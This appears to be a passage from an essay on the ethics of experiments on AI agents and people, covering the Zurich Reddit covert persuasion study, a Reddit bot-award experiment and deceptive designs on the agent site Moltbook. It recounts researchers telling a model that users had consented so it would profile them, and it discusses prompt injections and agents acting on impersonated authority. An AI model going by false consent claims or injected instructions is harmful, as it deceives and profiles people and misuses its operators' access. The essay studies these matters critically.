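One hypothetical test case is a mild perturbation in which a labelled research account upvotes one new post from each of 500 randomly chosen Moltbook agents. For a week afterwards, the researchers compare how often those agents post with how often another 500 agents do. The example assumes the board has decided that the operators are human subjects, since otherwise there would be no consent requirement to waive.

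**The study must involve no more than minimal risk.** Any harm must be no more likely and no greater than what people face in daily life or in routine examinations. A vote contains no text that could act as an instruction, and agents on Moltbook receive votes all the time. However, votes can make a post more visible to other agents. In Gautam and colleagues' archive, 0.35% of posts matched the wording of prompt injections and 1.95% matched patterns typical of schemes to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency. At those rates, upvoting 500 random posts would promote about two possible prompt injections and ten possible cryptocurrency schemes, so the researchers would have to screen the posts before voting.

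The board also needs to choose a standard for ordinary risk. The Menlo working group suggested comparing a study's risks with those people face in normal use of the technology. On a site with so much spam and so many hidden commands, almost any study could pass that test. A better standard would be the risks a well-run agent faces on an uneventful day.

**The research must be impracticable without the waiver.** The upvote study probably does not meet this condition. *The Menlo Report* gives the examples of a study of internet traffic from millions of users and a study of a botnet of hundreds of thousands of home computers. The upvote study needs only 1,000 agents, and nearly all Moltbook agents display an owner's handle. The team could invite operators, accept those who volunteer and give votes to a random half of their agents. That would show whether votes change how often an agent posts.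 A waiver would be easier to justify if the researchers needed to know the effect across the whole platform, including agents whose operators never answer messages.

**If the study uses identifiable private information, using that information in a form that doesn't identify people must be impracticable.** The researchers in the upvote study don't need to know who anyone is, so they can discard the owners' handles and replace the agents' names with random codes. The names matter because an agent's profile on Moltbook leads to its owner. Quoting posts in the published paper would undo some of this protection, since readers could search for the text.

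**The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.** One vote is unlikely to harm an operator's welfare. The researchers can withdraw the votes at the end, but agents may already have read the promoted posts by then. Rights are less simple, because a board's waiver does not exempt researchers from laws that require consent for access to protected information.

**Where appropriate, subjects must receive more information afterwards.** The researchers could post an explanation on Moltbook and message the operators they can reach on X. According to *The Menlo Report*, boards often require this kind of notice and let people have their data destroyed.

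With screening and coded names, the study has a reasonable chance of meeting four of the conditions, but the researchers would struggle to explain why they couldn't use volunteers.

### A treatment that seemed harmless

Ethics boards approve some live experiments on people who have not agreed to take part. Hiroki Oda, Kinga Makovi, Taha Yasseri and Milena Tsvetkova ran one on Reddit from April 2025 to January 2026 with ethics approval from the London School of Economics, and reported it in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They tested whether small rewards would make people more active, and whether it mattered if the reward came from a bot.

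As a precaution, the team chose 12 communities devoted to general advice and knowledge, and left out those about politics, mental health and self-help. Within the 12, it filtered out posts and comments on sensitive subjects, first with a list of words and then with OpenAI's GPT-4. But using GPT-4 meant sending people's writing to OpenAI, including posts that turned out to be too sensitive for the study. The researchers argued that OpenAI already had access to Reddit's data.

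The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post or comment to one of nine conditions. In eight conditions, the author received a short private message and an award worth one dollar that other users could see. The award came either from an account labelled as a bot or from one made to look human. The message praised the author's reasoning, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. In the ninth condition, the author received nothing. There were 2,442 observations, with 263 to 275 in each condition.

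Oda and colleagues expected awards to have some influence, and predicted that a bot would have more influence when it cited logic or a lottery than when it praised feelings or morals. None of the awards made people significantly more active. People who received a lottery award from the bot posted and commented less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing (p = 0.027), and wrote less text in total (p = 0.009).

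A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the award had no effect. When researchers make many comparisons, some will produce low p-values by chance. The team had planned to correct for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows, but reported uncorrected values. Even with only the eight comparisons between an award and no award for a single outcome, the lowest p-value would have to be under about 0.006 to pass. The p-value for the drop in activity is above that threshold, so the drop could well be due to chance.

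The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the bot's awards discouraged anyone. It does show that researchers can know little in advance about the effects of a treatment that everyone regards as harmless. A small gift with a friendly message looks very safe, yet the worst result came from one of the two messages the team had expected to work best for a bot.

Some of the design choices may have made harm more likely. The researchers picked relatively inexperienced users, with fewer than 500 comments and 100 posts, and reached them before others had voted or replied, partly to give the awards more impact. But such users may also be easier to put off. When researchers propose to study the people most likely to respond, a review board should ask what happens if those people respond badly.

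Oda and colleagues could not settle the matter with a larger sample either. They wrote that collecting more data would be ethically problematic because the awards did not seem to bring any benefit. They also acknowledged that they had worked without consent and with mild deception, since both accounts were automated and the praise had nothing to do with what people had written. The study therefore ended with a possible harm that the researchers could not responsibly confirm. They might have avoided this by asking beforehand what they would do if activity fell.

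The same caution applies to votes on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues compared what 9,214 agents wrote before and after their most upvoted post. After it, 71% of the agents wrote posts that were less similar to the interests declared in their profiles. The votes may not be the cause, because the study also found that agents move away from their declared interests over time anyway. But if they are, an operator who set up an agent to discuss chemistry could find it writing about whatever had been popular instead. Before asking a review board to accept that an upvote is harmless, researchers can test for this effect by upvoting a random half of a group of volunteers' agents.

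## The 2025 Reddit experiment: a covert deployment step by step

Shortly before Oda and colleagues began giving awards on Reddit, a team at the University of Zurich finished a much more intrusive experiment there. Both teams went ahead without consent. The Zurich team tried to change people's opinions by posting AI-written comments from accounts that looked like ordinary users. Much of what went wrong could happen again on a platform for agents.

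### How the experiment worked

In April 2024 an ethics committee at the university reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion. The Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The researchers wanted to know how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. In their anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they argued that many earlier experiments had relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed.

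The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can publicly award a "delta" to a reply that changed their view, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion.

The accounts posted from November 2024 to March 2025. The Washington Post (2025) reports that the team started with 34 accounts, but Reddit shadow-banned 21 within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from other users without telling the owner. The remaining 13 accounts together wrote about 10 to 15 comments a day.

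The software handled each new post in six steps:

1. A model discarded the post if answering it required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability.
3. In the personalised condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
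4. One or more models drafted 16 replies.
5. Another model picked the best draft in a knockout tournament.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. Before each comment went up, a team member read it to check that it was not harmful or unethical.

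Sources differ on the number of comments. The abstract mentions 1,061 posts that received a comment. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive, and the version analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads. The team wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, which may explain part of the difference. The archive also covers five subreddits, although the abstract describes posting in only one.

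### False consent and false identities

Although nobody had consented, the researchers told the model in the prompt for profiling users that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, which also suggests clues such as regional slang and mentions of a first job.

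The researchers declined to answer 404 Media's questions. The most likely explanation for the sentence is that they expected the model to refuse to profile strangers, or had already seen it refuse. A refusal would have been one of the few remaining checks on the study, since the ethics committee had finished its review months earlier. The sentence also suggests that whoever wrote it understood that profiling people normally requires their consent.

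The comments contained invented life stories. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one account described being a victim of statutory rape at 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" in a comment critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. These examples come from 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

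*How Far Did They Go?*, by Jaidka and Ahmed, found first-person identity claims in 657 of the released comments (42.9%). They used a language model to label the comments and checked a sample of 100 identity labels by hand. The category includes ordinary claims about a job or political leaning, so the share of comments that invented a trauma or an ethnicity must be smaller.

Human reviewers had screened and approved all of these comments. They were apparently looking for abusive or dangerous text and did not consider a false story harmful if its tone was reasonable. They could easily have applied a stricter rule and rejected any comment in which the language model claimed a childhood, job or ethnicity, since it has none of these.

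### What the results can support

According to the abstract, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The 95% intervals below show roughly how far chance could have moved each figure.

| Condition | Share of comments earning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
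| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, so those conditions can be fairly compared with one another. Comparing them with the human baseline is less fair, because that baseline comes from whoever chose to reply, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers partly address this in the abstract by comparing the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised condition would have ranked in the 99th percentile of that group. The researchers also report that the result held after adjusting for how quickly the AI replied.

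Missing data are a larger problem. The team dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. People who delete a post may be less likely to have changed their minds, so dropping those posts could inflate the AI's success rate. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining posts produced around 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts had produced none, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline. Deletions could therefore explain much of the AI's advantage, but not all of it.

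The study also didn't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of its lies. *How Far Did They Go?* found that 64.7% of the released comments appealed to personal experience, and some posters may have changed their minds only because they thought they were talking to a survivor or a counsellor. The results therefore don't show how persuasive an honest AI would be, though this may not matter much to someone worried about propaganda, since a propagandist would lie too.

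Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the team did not control for bots and trolls among the people it was trying to persuade. The team also did not check whether anyone still held the new view a week later. Posters on r/ChangeMyView ask to be argued with, so a high rate of deltas there is weak evidence of how people who have not asked would respond.

The researchers inferred posters' ethnicity and politics without their consent in order to personalise some of the comments. The personalised comments did about one percentage point better than the generic ones, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

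The researchers also reported that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and took this as a warning about how easily bots could blend in. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, however, a Reddit spokesperson said the company's systems had identified most of the accounts before the team disclosed the experiment. Pursuit asks why, if so, Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning them.

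### What the ethics committee could and could not do

*Can AI Change Your View?* says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. University spokespeople, however, said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers remained responsible for how they conducted the project.

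The experiment was incompatible with the committee's advice about rules, because r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments and Reddit forbids misleading impersonation. To follow the advice, the team would have had to get the moderators' permission for an exception or give up posting covertly. The committee could only give its opinion, so it could not hold the project back until the team chose one of these, and the team went ahead. American boards, by contrast, can withhold the waiver that a study without consent needs.

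The committee may not have reviewed the final design. Notebookcheck reports that, according to the moderators, the plan the committee saw involved "values-based arguments", and the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without seeking another review. If the moderators are right, nobody outside the team assessed the profiling before it began.

### Disclosure, punishment and the dispute over publication

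The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the posting had ended. They described this contact as a planned disclosure step, admitted breaking the community's rule on AI comments and argued that the importance of the topic justified breaking it. The moderators filed a complaint with the university. They asked it to stop publication, discipline the researchers and issue a public apology, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

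The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said it had no power to block publication. In a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university also defended the study, calling its insights important and its risks, including trauma, "minimal". It concluded that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

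On 26 April the moderators told their community about the experiment. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team. By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish, a decision the university said they made voluntarily. They later apologised to the community and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

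The moderators' main argument against publication was that it would encourage others to run similar experiments. This is reasonable, since a published paper is much of what a researcher gains from such a study. But withholding the results doesn't help the people who were deceived, and it prevents others from checking the work or learning from it.

In practice, the decision not to publish worked badly in two ways. The abstract was already circulating, and news reports repeated the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The released comments are also not labelled by condition or model, so outsiders can't recalculate the rates and the public has no good way to test the claim.

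The faculty's ethics committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experimenting on them. The university also promised to investigate the incident. Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced an outcome of the investigation or the legal demands since then, and in June 2026 *How Far Did They Go?* still described the researchers as unknown. It is therefore unclear whether the committee has put the new review process into practice.

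The affair has made research harder for others. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that by late May 2025 Reddit was increasing its efforts to verify that users were human. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda and colleagues report that two of their supposedly human accounts received shadow bans six months into the work. They link Reddit's tougher stance to the spread of language models and their documented abuse, for which they cite coverage of the Zurich case. Their own accounts were also covert, so Reddit had some reason to act against them.

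### The case for the researchers, and the replies

The researchers' first defence is that anyone with a modest budget could run the same software to influence an election, and would not tell the moderators afterwards. Tom Bartlett covered the case for The Atlantic under a headline calling it the worst internet research ethics violation he had seen. In an interview with NPR (2025), he agreed that the researchers' question was important and pointed out that nobody would have known about the experiment if the team had not revealed it.

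The researchers argued that participants had to be unaware they were talking to a machine, because people who know may respond differently. They also considered the risks low because posters had invited counterarguments and a person had read every comment before it was posted. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they said the potential benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The harm was probably slight for a typical poster, who received one more counterargument on a topic such as teachers' pay.

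Critics pointed to different harms. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, wrote on Bluesky that manipulating people through deception and without consent was not low-risk, and that the community's distressed response was evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the community could work without that trust. A statement by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, also listed among those harmed the marginalised groups whom the accounts had impersonated and researchers who depend on public trust.

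A reviewer who considers one poster at a time will mostly miss these harms. A made-up survivor story may not affect the person who reads it but still give everyone else in the community a reason to doubt the next survivor. Even when risks are low, participants must be told about them because taking part in a study is a service, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

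Later studies also weaken the claim that secrecy was necessary. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people who had given informed consent but were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers did. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied chatbots with hidden incentives. Participants consented to the procedures without knowing about the incentives, and received a full explanation at the end of the session.

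*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) offers some support to each side. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

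This supports the Zurich team's belief that ordinary survey experiments can be misleading about persuasion in daily life. But Kalla got the evidence by giving study participants a chatbot, without posting as fake people in a public forum. None of these results existed when the Zurich team planned its work, so they are more useful for guiding future researchers than for judging that team.

The team had milder options in 2024. The moderators publish a list of studies their community has taken part in, and told Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, though according to The Washington Post they would have refused this experiment. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the subreddit, without posting anything. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) reports a study in communities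 hostile to scientists that used accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots. Members could find this out by checking the profiles, though some may never have looked.

A downloaded copy of the forum cannot show how real posters would respond, and visibly labeling AI comments might change the response. The researchers may therefore have needed posters who did not know which comments came from AI. They did not need to invent rape survivors or infer anyone's ethnicity for that, and the importance of the question does not excuse doing so.

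### Which objections apply to agents

Moltbook welcomes AI agents, so an AI account there does not break a rule against AI. The wider complaint about the Zurich team was that it knew the community's rules and decided its research mattered more. That complaint still applies on Moltbook, because a platform can welcome agents without agreeing to experiments on them.

Damage to trust is harder to judge. One more deceptive account might do little further harm on Moltbook, where readers already face spam, cryptocurrency schemes and people posing as agents, but the Zurich team could have said something similar about Reddit, where bots were common long before the team arrived. Planted posts also mislead people who study Moltbook to learn what agents do on their own. If the researchers never identify their accounts, the posts will stay in public archives as apparent examples of natural behaviour.

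False identities remain objectionable when the immediate reader is an agent, because people can read Moltbook too and an agent may repeat a moving but invented story to its operator as fact. A false claim of authority could be worse, because a deceived agent can act on it at once, as the agent Ash did when a researcher impersonated its owner. A Reddit user deceived by a fake counsellor might change an opinion.

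Researchers could profile Moltbook operators in almost the same way the Zurich software profiled Reddit users. Moltbook agents often write about the people they work for, so a model could use their posts to guess an operator's age, ethnicity or politics. Telling the model that the operators had consented would be a lie, as it was when the Zurich researchers said it about Reddit users.

The objection about manipulating a person's beliefs changes most when the subject is an AI agent. The Zurich team tried to change what people thought about politics and ethics while hiding who was speaking. An agent that adopts a new position after reading a post has not suffered that wrong, unless present systems have interests of their own. Its operator might still be wronged, because the agent could pass the argument on as its own advice. Kalla's result gives some reason to expect small effects on political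 opinion, but it concerns one economic policy and doesn't cover agents that recommend a purchase or edit a file based on what they read.

Researchers on Moltbook also can't be sure that they are persuading only agents. Reddit users raised the reverse question when they asked whether the Zurich team could tell that its targets were human. Some of the replies to a persuasive post on Moltbook would probably come from people, and the original objection applies in full to them.

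## Deciding whether other agents may be deceived

A researcher owes the people who read Moltbook the same honesty as the people who read Reddit. It is less clear what a researcher owes an agent that reads a false post when no person is watching. Deceiving an agent means giving it false or misleading text so that it acts as if the text were true, whether or not it has beliefs in the way a person does.

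### Four things a researcher may hide or falsify

Political scientists often run field experiments on people who don't know about them. *Principles of Ethics for Human Subjects Research and Guidance* sorts the deception involved by whether it concerns who the researchers are, what they are doing, why they are doing it or the state of the world. A committee of the American Political Science Association proposed this guidance in 2019, and the association adopted it in April 2020.

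A slightly different division works better for agents:

- **The account's link to a study.** A probe agent may pose as an ordinary agent, or not mention who runs it.
- **The study's purpose.** A labelled research account may claim to study shopping habits when it is measuring whether agents reveal their operators' budgets.
- **Facts stated in a post.** The post may describe a product or an event that does not exist.
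- **The reason for an action.** The post may tell agents to open a link to reserve a place, when the link only counts who opens it.

APSA would probably class a false reason as misinformation, but with agents it should have its own entry. A false reason is meant to make the agent act, using whatever access its operator has given it, whereas an agent can read a false fact and do nothing with it.

Hiding the purpose is often the mildest of these deceptions, since few operators care which hypothesis a team is testing. The budget study is an exception, because many operators would refuse to take part if they knew its purpose. APSA advises against deception when researchers have good reason to believe that participants would have said no.

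Researchers can also deceive by staying silent. APSA counts failing to tell people they are in a study as deception, although it allows covert observation of anonymised public behaviour. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* cites a philosopher's argument that banning explicit deception while permitting implicit deception is inconsistent. On an agent platform, there is still a practical reason to treat the two differently. An agent or its operator can ask an unlabelled account whether it belongs to a study, and a truthful answer ends the deception. Researchers who plan to stay silent should therefore decide in advance to answer that question honestly.

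### Whether an agent can be wronged

One objection to deceiving an agent is that it wrongs the agent itself. The objection holds only if the agent has interests of its own, and nobody has shown that current language models do.

In *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running Microsoft AI, worried that people would believe in the illusion of conscious AI so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Some academics argue that any being with a "non-negligible chance" of being conscious deserves moral consideration. In the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), Suleyman called applying this principle "both premature and dangerous", arguing that it would feed the delusions of vulnerable people and complicate existing struggles for rights.

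These are reasons to be careful about what the public comes to believe, but they aren't evidence about whether a model has interests. A researcher can avoid lying to an agent without claiming that it is conscious.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes the precautionary case with a thought experiment about Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, then erase her memory and adjust her if she behaves badly. The paper lists deception among ten ways they plausibly wrong her. It also assumes that taking an undue moral risk with someone can wrong them even if no harm results.

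Emma is an easy case because she resembles a human brain and, in the story, the science of consciousness supports treating her as conscious. Neither is true of a language model that shops for headphones. The argument about risk still applies to the model, but the probability that there is anyone to wrong is much lower and very uncertain.

There is also a proposal for an ethics board for experiments on AI systems, modelled on the boards that review research on people. According to the proposal, current models are unlikely to matter morally, and a complete ban on deception would defeat the purpose of many experiments. Researchers would instead define clearly when deception is allowed, document these exceptions and apply them consistently.

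Other writers want AI companies to be honest with their own models. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which its authors call a rough research note, gives several reasons. A company may owe something to the systems it creates, and it may one day want to bargain with a model whose goals differ from its own. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies list the situations in which honest negotiation with an AI would be valuable, and avoid deceiving AIs into thinking they are in one of those situations.

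Both proposals support a narrow rule that researchers should never pose as a model's developer and offer the model a deal. Neither requires strangers on the internet to be truthful to every agent.

Concern for the agent is a weak reason to abandon an otherwise justified study, but it can still affect the design. An operator's consent protects the operator but not the agent. Moving the study to a closed laboratory does not protect the agent either, and running a hundred copies there could mean deceiving a hundred agents instead of one. Researchers who give some weight to the possibility that deception harms the agent can run no more copies than they need, and avoid stories of threat or betrayal when a mundane falsehood would answer the question. Both precautions take little enough effort to be worthwhile even if such harm is very unlikely.

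### The operator who relies on the agent

An agent acts for somebody else, so lying to it can harm a person who never saw the lie. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this relationship as delegation, in which a person exercises their own rights through an authorised delegate, who claims no new ones. It compares the delegate to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, where blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) adds that the user must be able to withdraw this authority, and that it can't exceed what the user may already do.

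Both papers are about whether platforms may shut agents out, but their reasoning also helps to show who is deceived when someone lies to an agent. If an agent's purchase counts as its operator's purchase, a false price misleads the operator through the agent. This is much like making a manager miss a meeting by leaving a false message with the secretary.

A lie told to an agent affects its operator if the agent reports the lie as fact, acts on it, or saves it in notes that shape later work. Some lies do not affect the operator. For example, an agent might answer an invented story with a joke and keep no record of it.

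Agents may also be easier to fool than human assistants. In a document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic warns that Claude often has limited context, can't always verify claims or consult a colleague, and that manipulation can be hard to detect from within a single conversation.

Operators who connect their agents to a site full of scams accept the risk that some strangers will lie, but accepting that risk doesn't give researchers permission to deceive their agents. *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) argues that people who gave OpenClaw access to their accounts made a reasonable choice and did not consent to hidden instructions from strangers.

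In an opinion piece, MacCleery also argues that probably no one is liable under American law when an injected instruction makes an agent send someone $500. MacCleery considers the platform, the developer, the plugin marketplace and the owner, but not the person who wrote the instruction, perhaps because scammers are hard to find. In an experiment, the researcher writes the instruction and can be found, and should promise before the study starts to repay any loss.

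### How the law treats a lie told to a machine

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a lie can be fraud even if only a machine receives it. Section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. A misleading statement counts as false, even if it is literally true, if the person making it knows it could mislead.

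Section 2(5) of the *Fraud Act 2006* extends this to statements sent to machines that handle messages, whether or not a person is at the other end. The Act's official notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine, and explain that it would be artificial to treat a false statement differently because only a machine or software received it. An agent that reads and answers offers seems to fit this description easily.

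Most deceptive research would still fall outside the offence. A team that posts a false claim to see whether agents repeat it usually doesn't intend to gain money or cost anyone else money. A team that invents a product and asks for a deposit would have a much weaker defence. According to the notes, no gain or loss has to take place, so a plan to refund the deposit might not protect the team if it meant to expose the operator to a risk of loss. The prosecution would also have to prove dishonesty. Approval from an ethics board might help the researchers dispute that, but it would not be conclusive.

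### Whether deception wears out trust

Even a lie that does an operator no harm may make honest messages harder to believe. Forethought describes how this happens at AI companies, where staff routinely lie to models in safety tests, so a model has good reason to suspect that a sincere offer is another test. Its draft policy would reserve a pair of markers for statements that the company promises are true. The company would remove the markers from outsiders' text and log each authorised use.

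An agent probably learns very little from a single false post. Reading it doesn't change the underlying model, and the agent may not keep a note of it. But posts and papers about deceptive studies could eventually enter the training data of later models. Forethought relies on the same process when it hopes that future models will read about honesty policies online. Nobody has measured how much a few research posts would affect those models.

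Some distrust would also be an improvement, since the agents in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory were too willing to help strangers. An operator may be better off if a false offer makes their agent more careful.

*Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* (Desposato, 2018) reports a survey in which members of the public and researchers judged two hypothetical experiments. Both groups reacted badly to deception and missing consent, especially when it was unclear whether the research served a good aim. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent. The survey was about experiments on people, so operators might mind less when a researcher lies only to their software. Researchers can find out by first describing the planned deception to a small sample of operators, as APSA suggests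 doing with representative participants.

The most damaging lies imitate the signals honest researchers need. If a team falsely labels an account as belonging to a university, posts an opt-out link that does nothing, or fakes a message from a model's developer, operators have less reason to trust genuine ones later. No ordinary study of agents justifies such lies, because they mainly harm people who had no part in the study.

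### What correspondence tests can and cannot justify

Researchers who want to deceive agents can point to correspondence testing, a respected method that has relied on deception for decades. In a correspondence test, researchers answer a job advertisement with two fictitious applications that are equally good but differ in one characteristic, such as a name that suggests an ethnic minority. If employers reply more often to one kind of applicant across many advertisements, that is evidence of discrimination. According to IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies*, the method has revealed hiring discrimination on almost every continent except Africa.

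One argument for the deception is that discrimination is hard to detect without it. Pager and Western (2012) explain that rejected applicants know little about the other candidates or the employer's needs, so they can rarely tell whether the employer discriminated. An employer who knows about a test may behave better than usual. Zschirnt (2016), in *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing*, adds that hiring is not a purely private matter and that the test only observes an employer's normal decisions. American courts have accepted evidence from testers in discrimination cases.

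Some defenders also argue that deception is already common in labour markets. This is a poor argument, because it would permit lying to anyone who is often lied to, including everyone on Moltbook.

Tests that use fictitious job applications take up employers' time. To limit this, most teams contact each company once, send at most two or three applications, and quickly decline any interview. Some people think these limits are not enough. Zschirnt describes two Swedish proposals that a law professor advised a research council to reject because employers risked financial loss and damage to their reputations. After a British government department sent out bogus applications, a critic quoted by Charlton in Personnel Today warned it not to appear to condone "underhand tactics".

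The analogy with agents fails in several places:

- **Who needs protection.** An employer who discriminates harms other people, often illegally. A gullible shopping agent mainly harms its own operator, so a deceptive test imposes its costs on the person it is supposed to help.
- **Other methods.** Researchers can't copy a hiring manager into a laboratory, but they can run a copy of OpenClaw there.
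- **Limits on the cost.** Reading an extra application takes a few minutes and ends with a polite refusal. An agent may continue a conversation for hours, spend money or save the falsehood.
- **Scale.** A program can send ten thousand false offers almost as easily as ten.

The analogy is much better when an agent makes decisions about other people. Suppose a landlord uses an agent to answer enquiries about flats. Matched enquiries under different names would test for the same kind of discrimination, and the landlord would have the same reason to behave better if warned. APSA allows deception in studies of discrimination, provided researchers justify it when they publish.

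Deception isn't always necessary, even in studies of discrimination. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) asked employers to rate CVs they knew were hypothetical, then used the ratings to match the employers with real job seekers, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. In *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?*, Landgrave (2021) reduced the deception in an experiment on the offices of American state legislators and still found discrimination against Hispanics. Neither result proves that an honest design always works, but a team that wants to use deception should explain why a similar design would fail.

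*Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies* (Butler and Desposato, 2022) suggests another constraint, that researchers donate time or money to the communities they might affect. They would commit to the donation before the study and show evidence of it when they publish. Researchers who had to compensate for the time they take would be less likely to run needlessly large studies.

### A false bargain, worked through

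Suppose a team wants to know how often shopping agents check a seller before agreeing to buy. An operator has asked one of these agents to find wireless headphones for less than $100. The team's probe agent, posing as a private seller on Moltbook, offers it a pair worth $90 for $40. The probe falsely claims that another buyer will take the headphones within the hour and asks for a $10 deposit, although the headphones don't exist.

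The operator starts paying before anyone sends a deposit. If the exchange takes ten calls to the model and each includes 100,000 tokens of history, the agent uses a million tokens, which cost the operator $3 at an illustrative price of $3 per million. The operator might then spend ten minutes reading about the offer and approving it.

The shopping agent may pass over a real pair at $80 while it waits for the probe agent, and the operator may later pay $95. The operator would then lose $15, and a seller who was never part of the study would lose a sale.

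The damage to trust can last longer. The operator may stop letting the agent buy anything, which wastes the work of setting it up. Or the agent may save a note that good headphones sell for $40 on Moltbook, and reject honest offers for weeks because they look too expensive.

If a team contacts 500 agents and one in ten misses a real offer, operators lose about $1,500 in tokens, $750 in higher prices and 83 hours of their time. The team can replace these invented figures with measurements from a pilot in its own laboratory.

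*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes grading research on deceptive AI by its risks rather than the researchers' intentions. Its criteria include severity, reversibility, scale and the vulnerability of those affected. They are meant for deceptive algorithms, but they also help here. The deposit makes the test more severe, the saved price makes it harder to reverse, and the team chooses the scale. Dropping the deposit is therefore an obvious first change, and would also remove the feature most likely to raise questions about fraud.

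The team can go much further by offering a real bargain. It recruits 60 operators who already want headphones and tells them that some offers their agents see this month will come from researchers. With the operators' permission, the team inserts these offers into the posts their agents fetch, so no other agent reads them.

| What the team could hide or falsify | Original test | Redesigned test |
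|---|---|---|
| Link to the study | An invented private seller | Operators know about the study, and the account answers truthfully if an agent asks |
| Purpose | Hidden from everyone | Operators know that the study is about how agents shop, and learn the details at the end |
| Facts | The headphones don't exist | The team sells real headphones at the stated price |
| Reason to hurry | An invented rival buyer | The team really withdraws the offer after an hour |

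The redesigned test uses a genuine offer but still measures nearly the same thing, because an agent has to decide whether to check the seller before it can know whether the offer is genuine. The team records whether the agent asks for proof that the headphones exist, and no money moves until the operator confirms the purchase.

Some deception remains, because operators don't know which offers belong to the study. According to *Guidance for Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, such research can be exempt under American rules only if participants agree in advance to be misled. A sentence on the consent page could cover this, though the study would also have to meet the other conditions for exemption.

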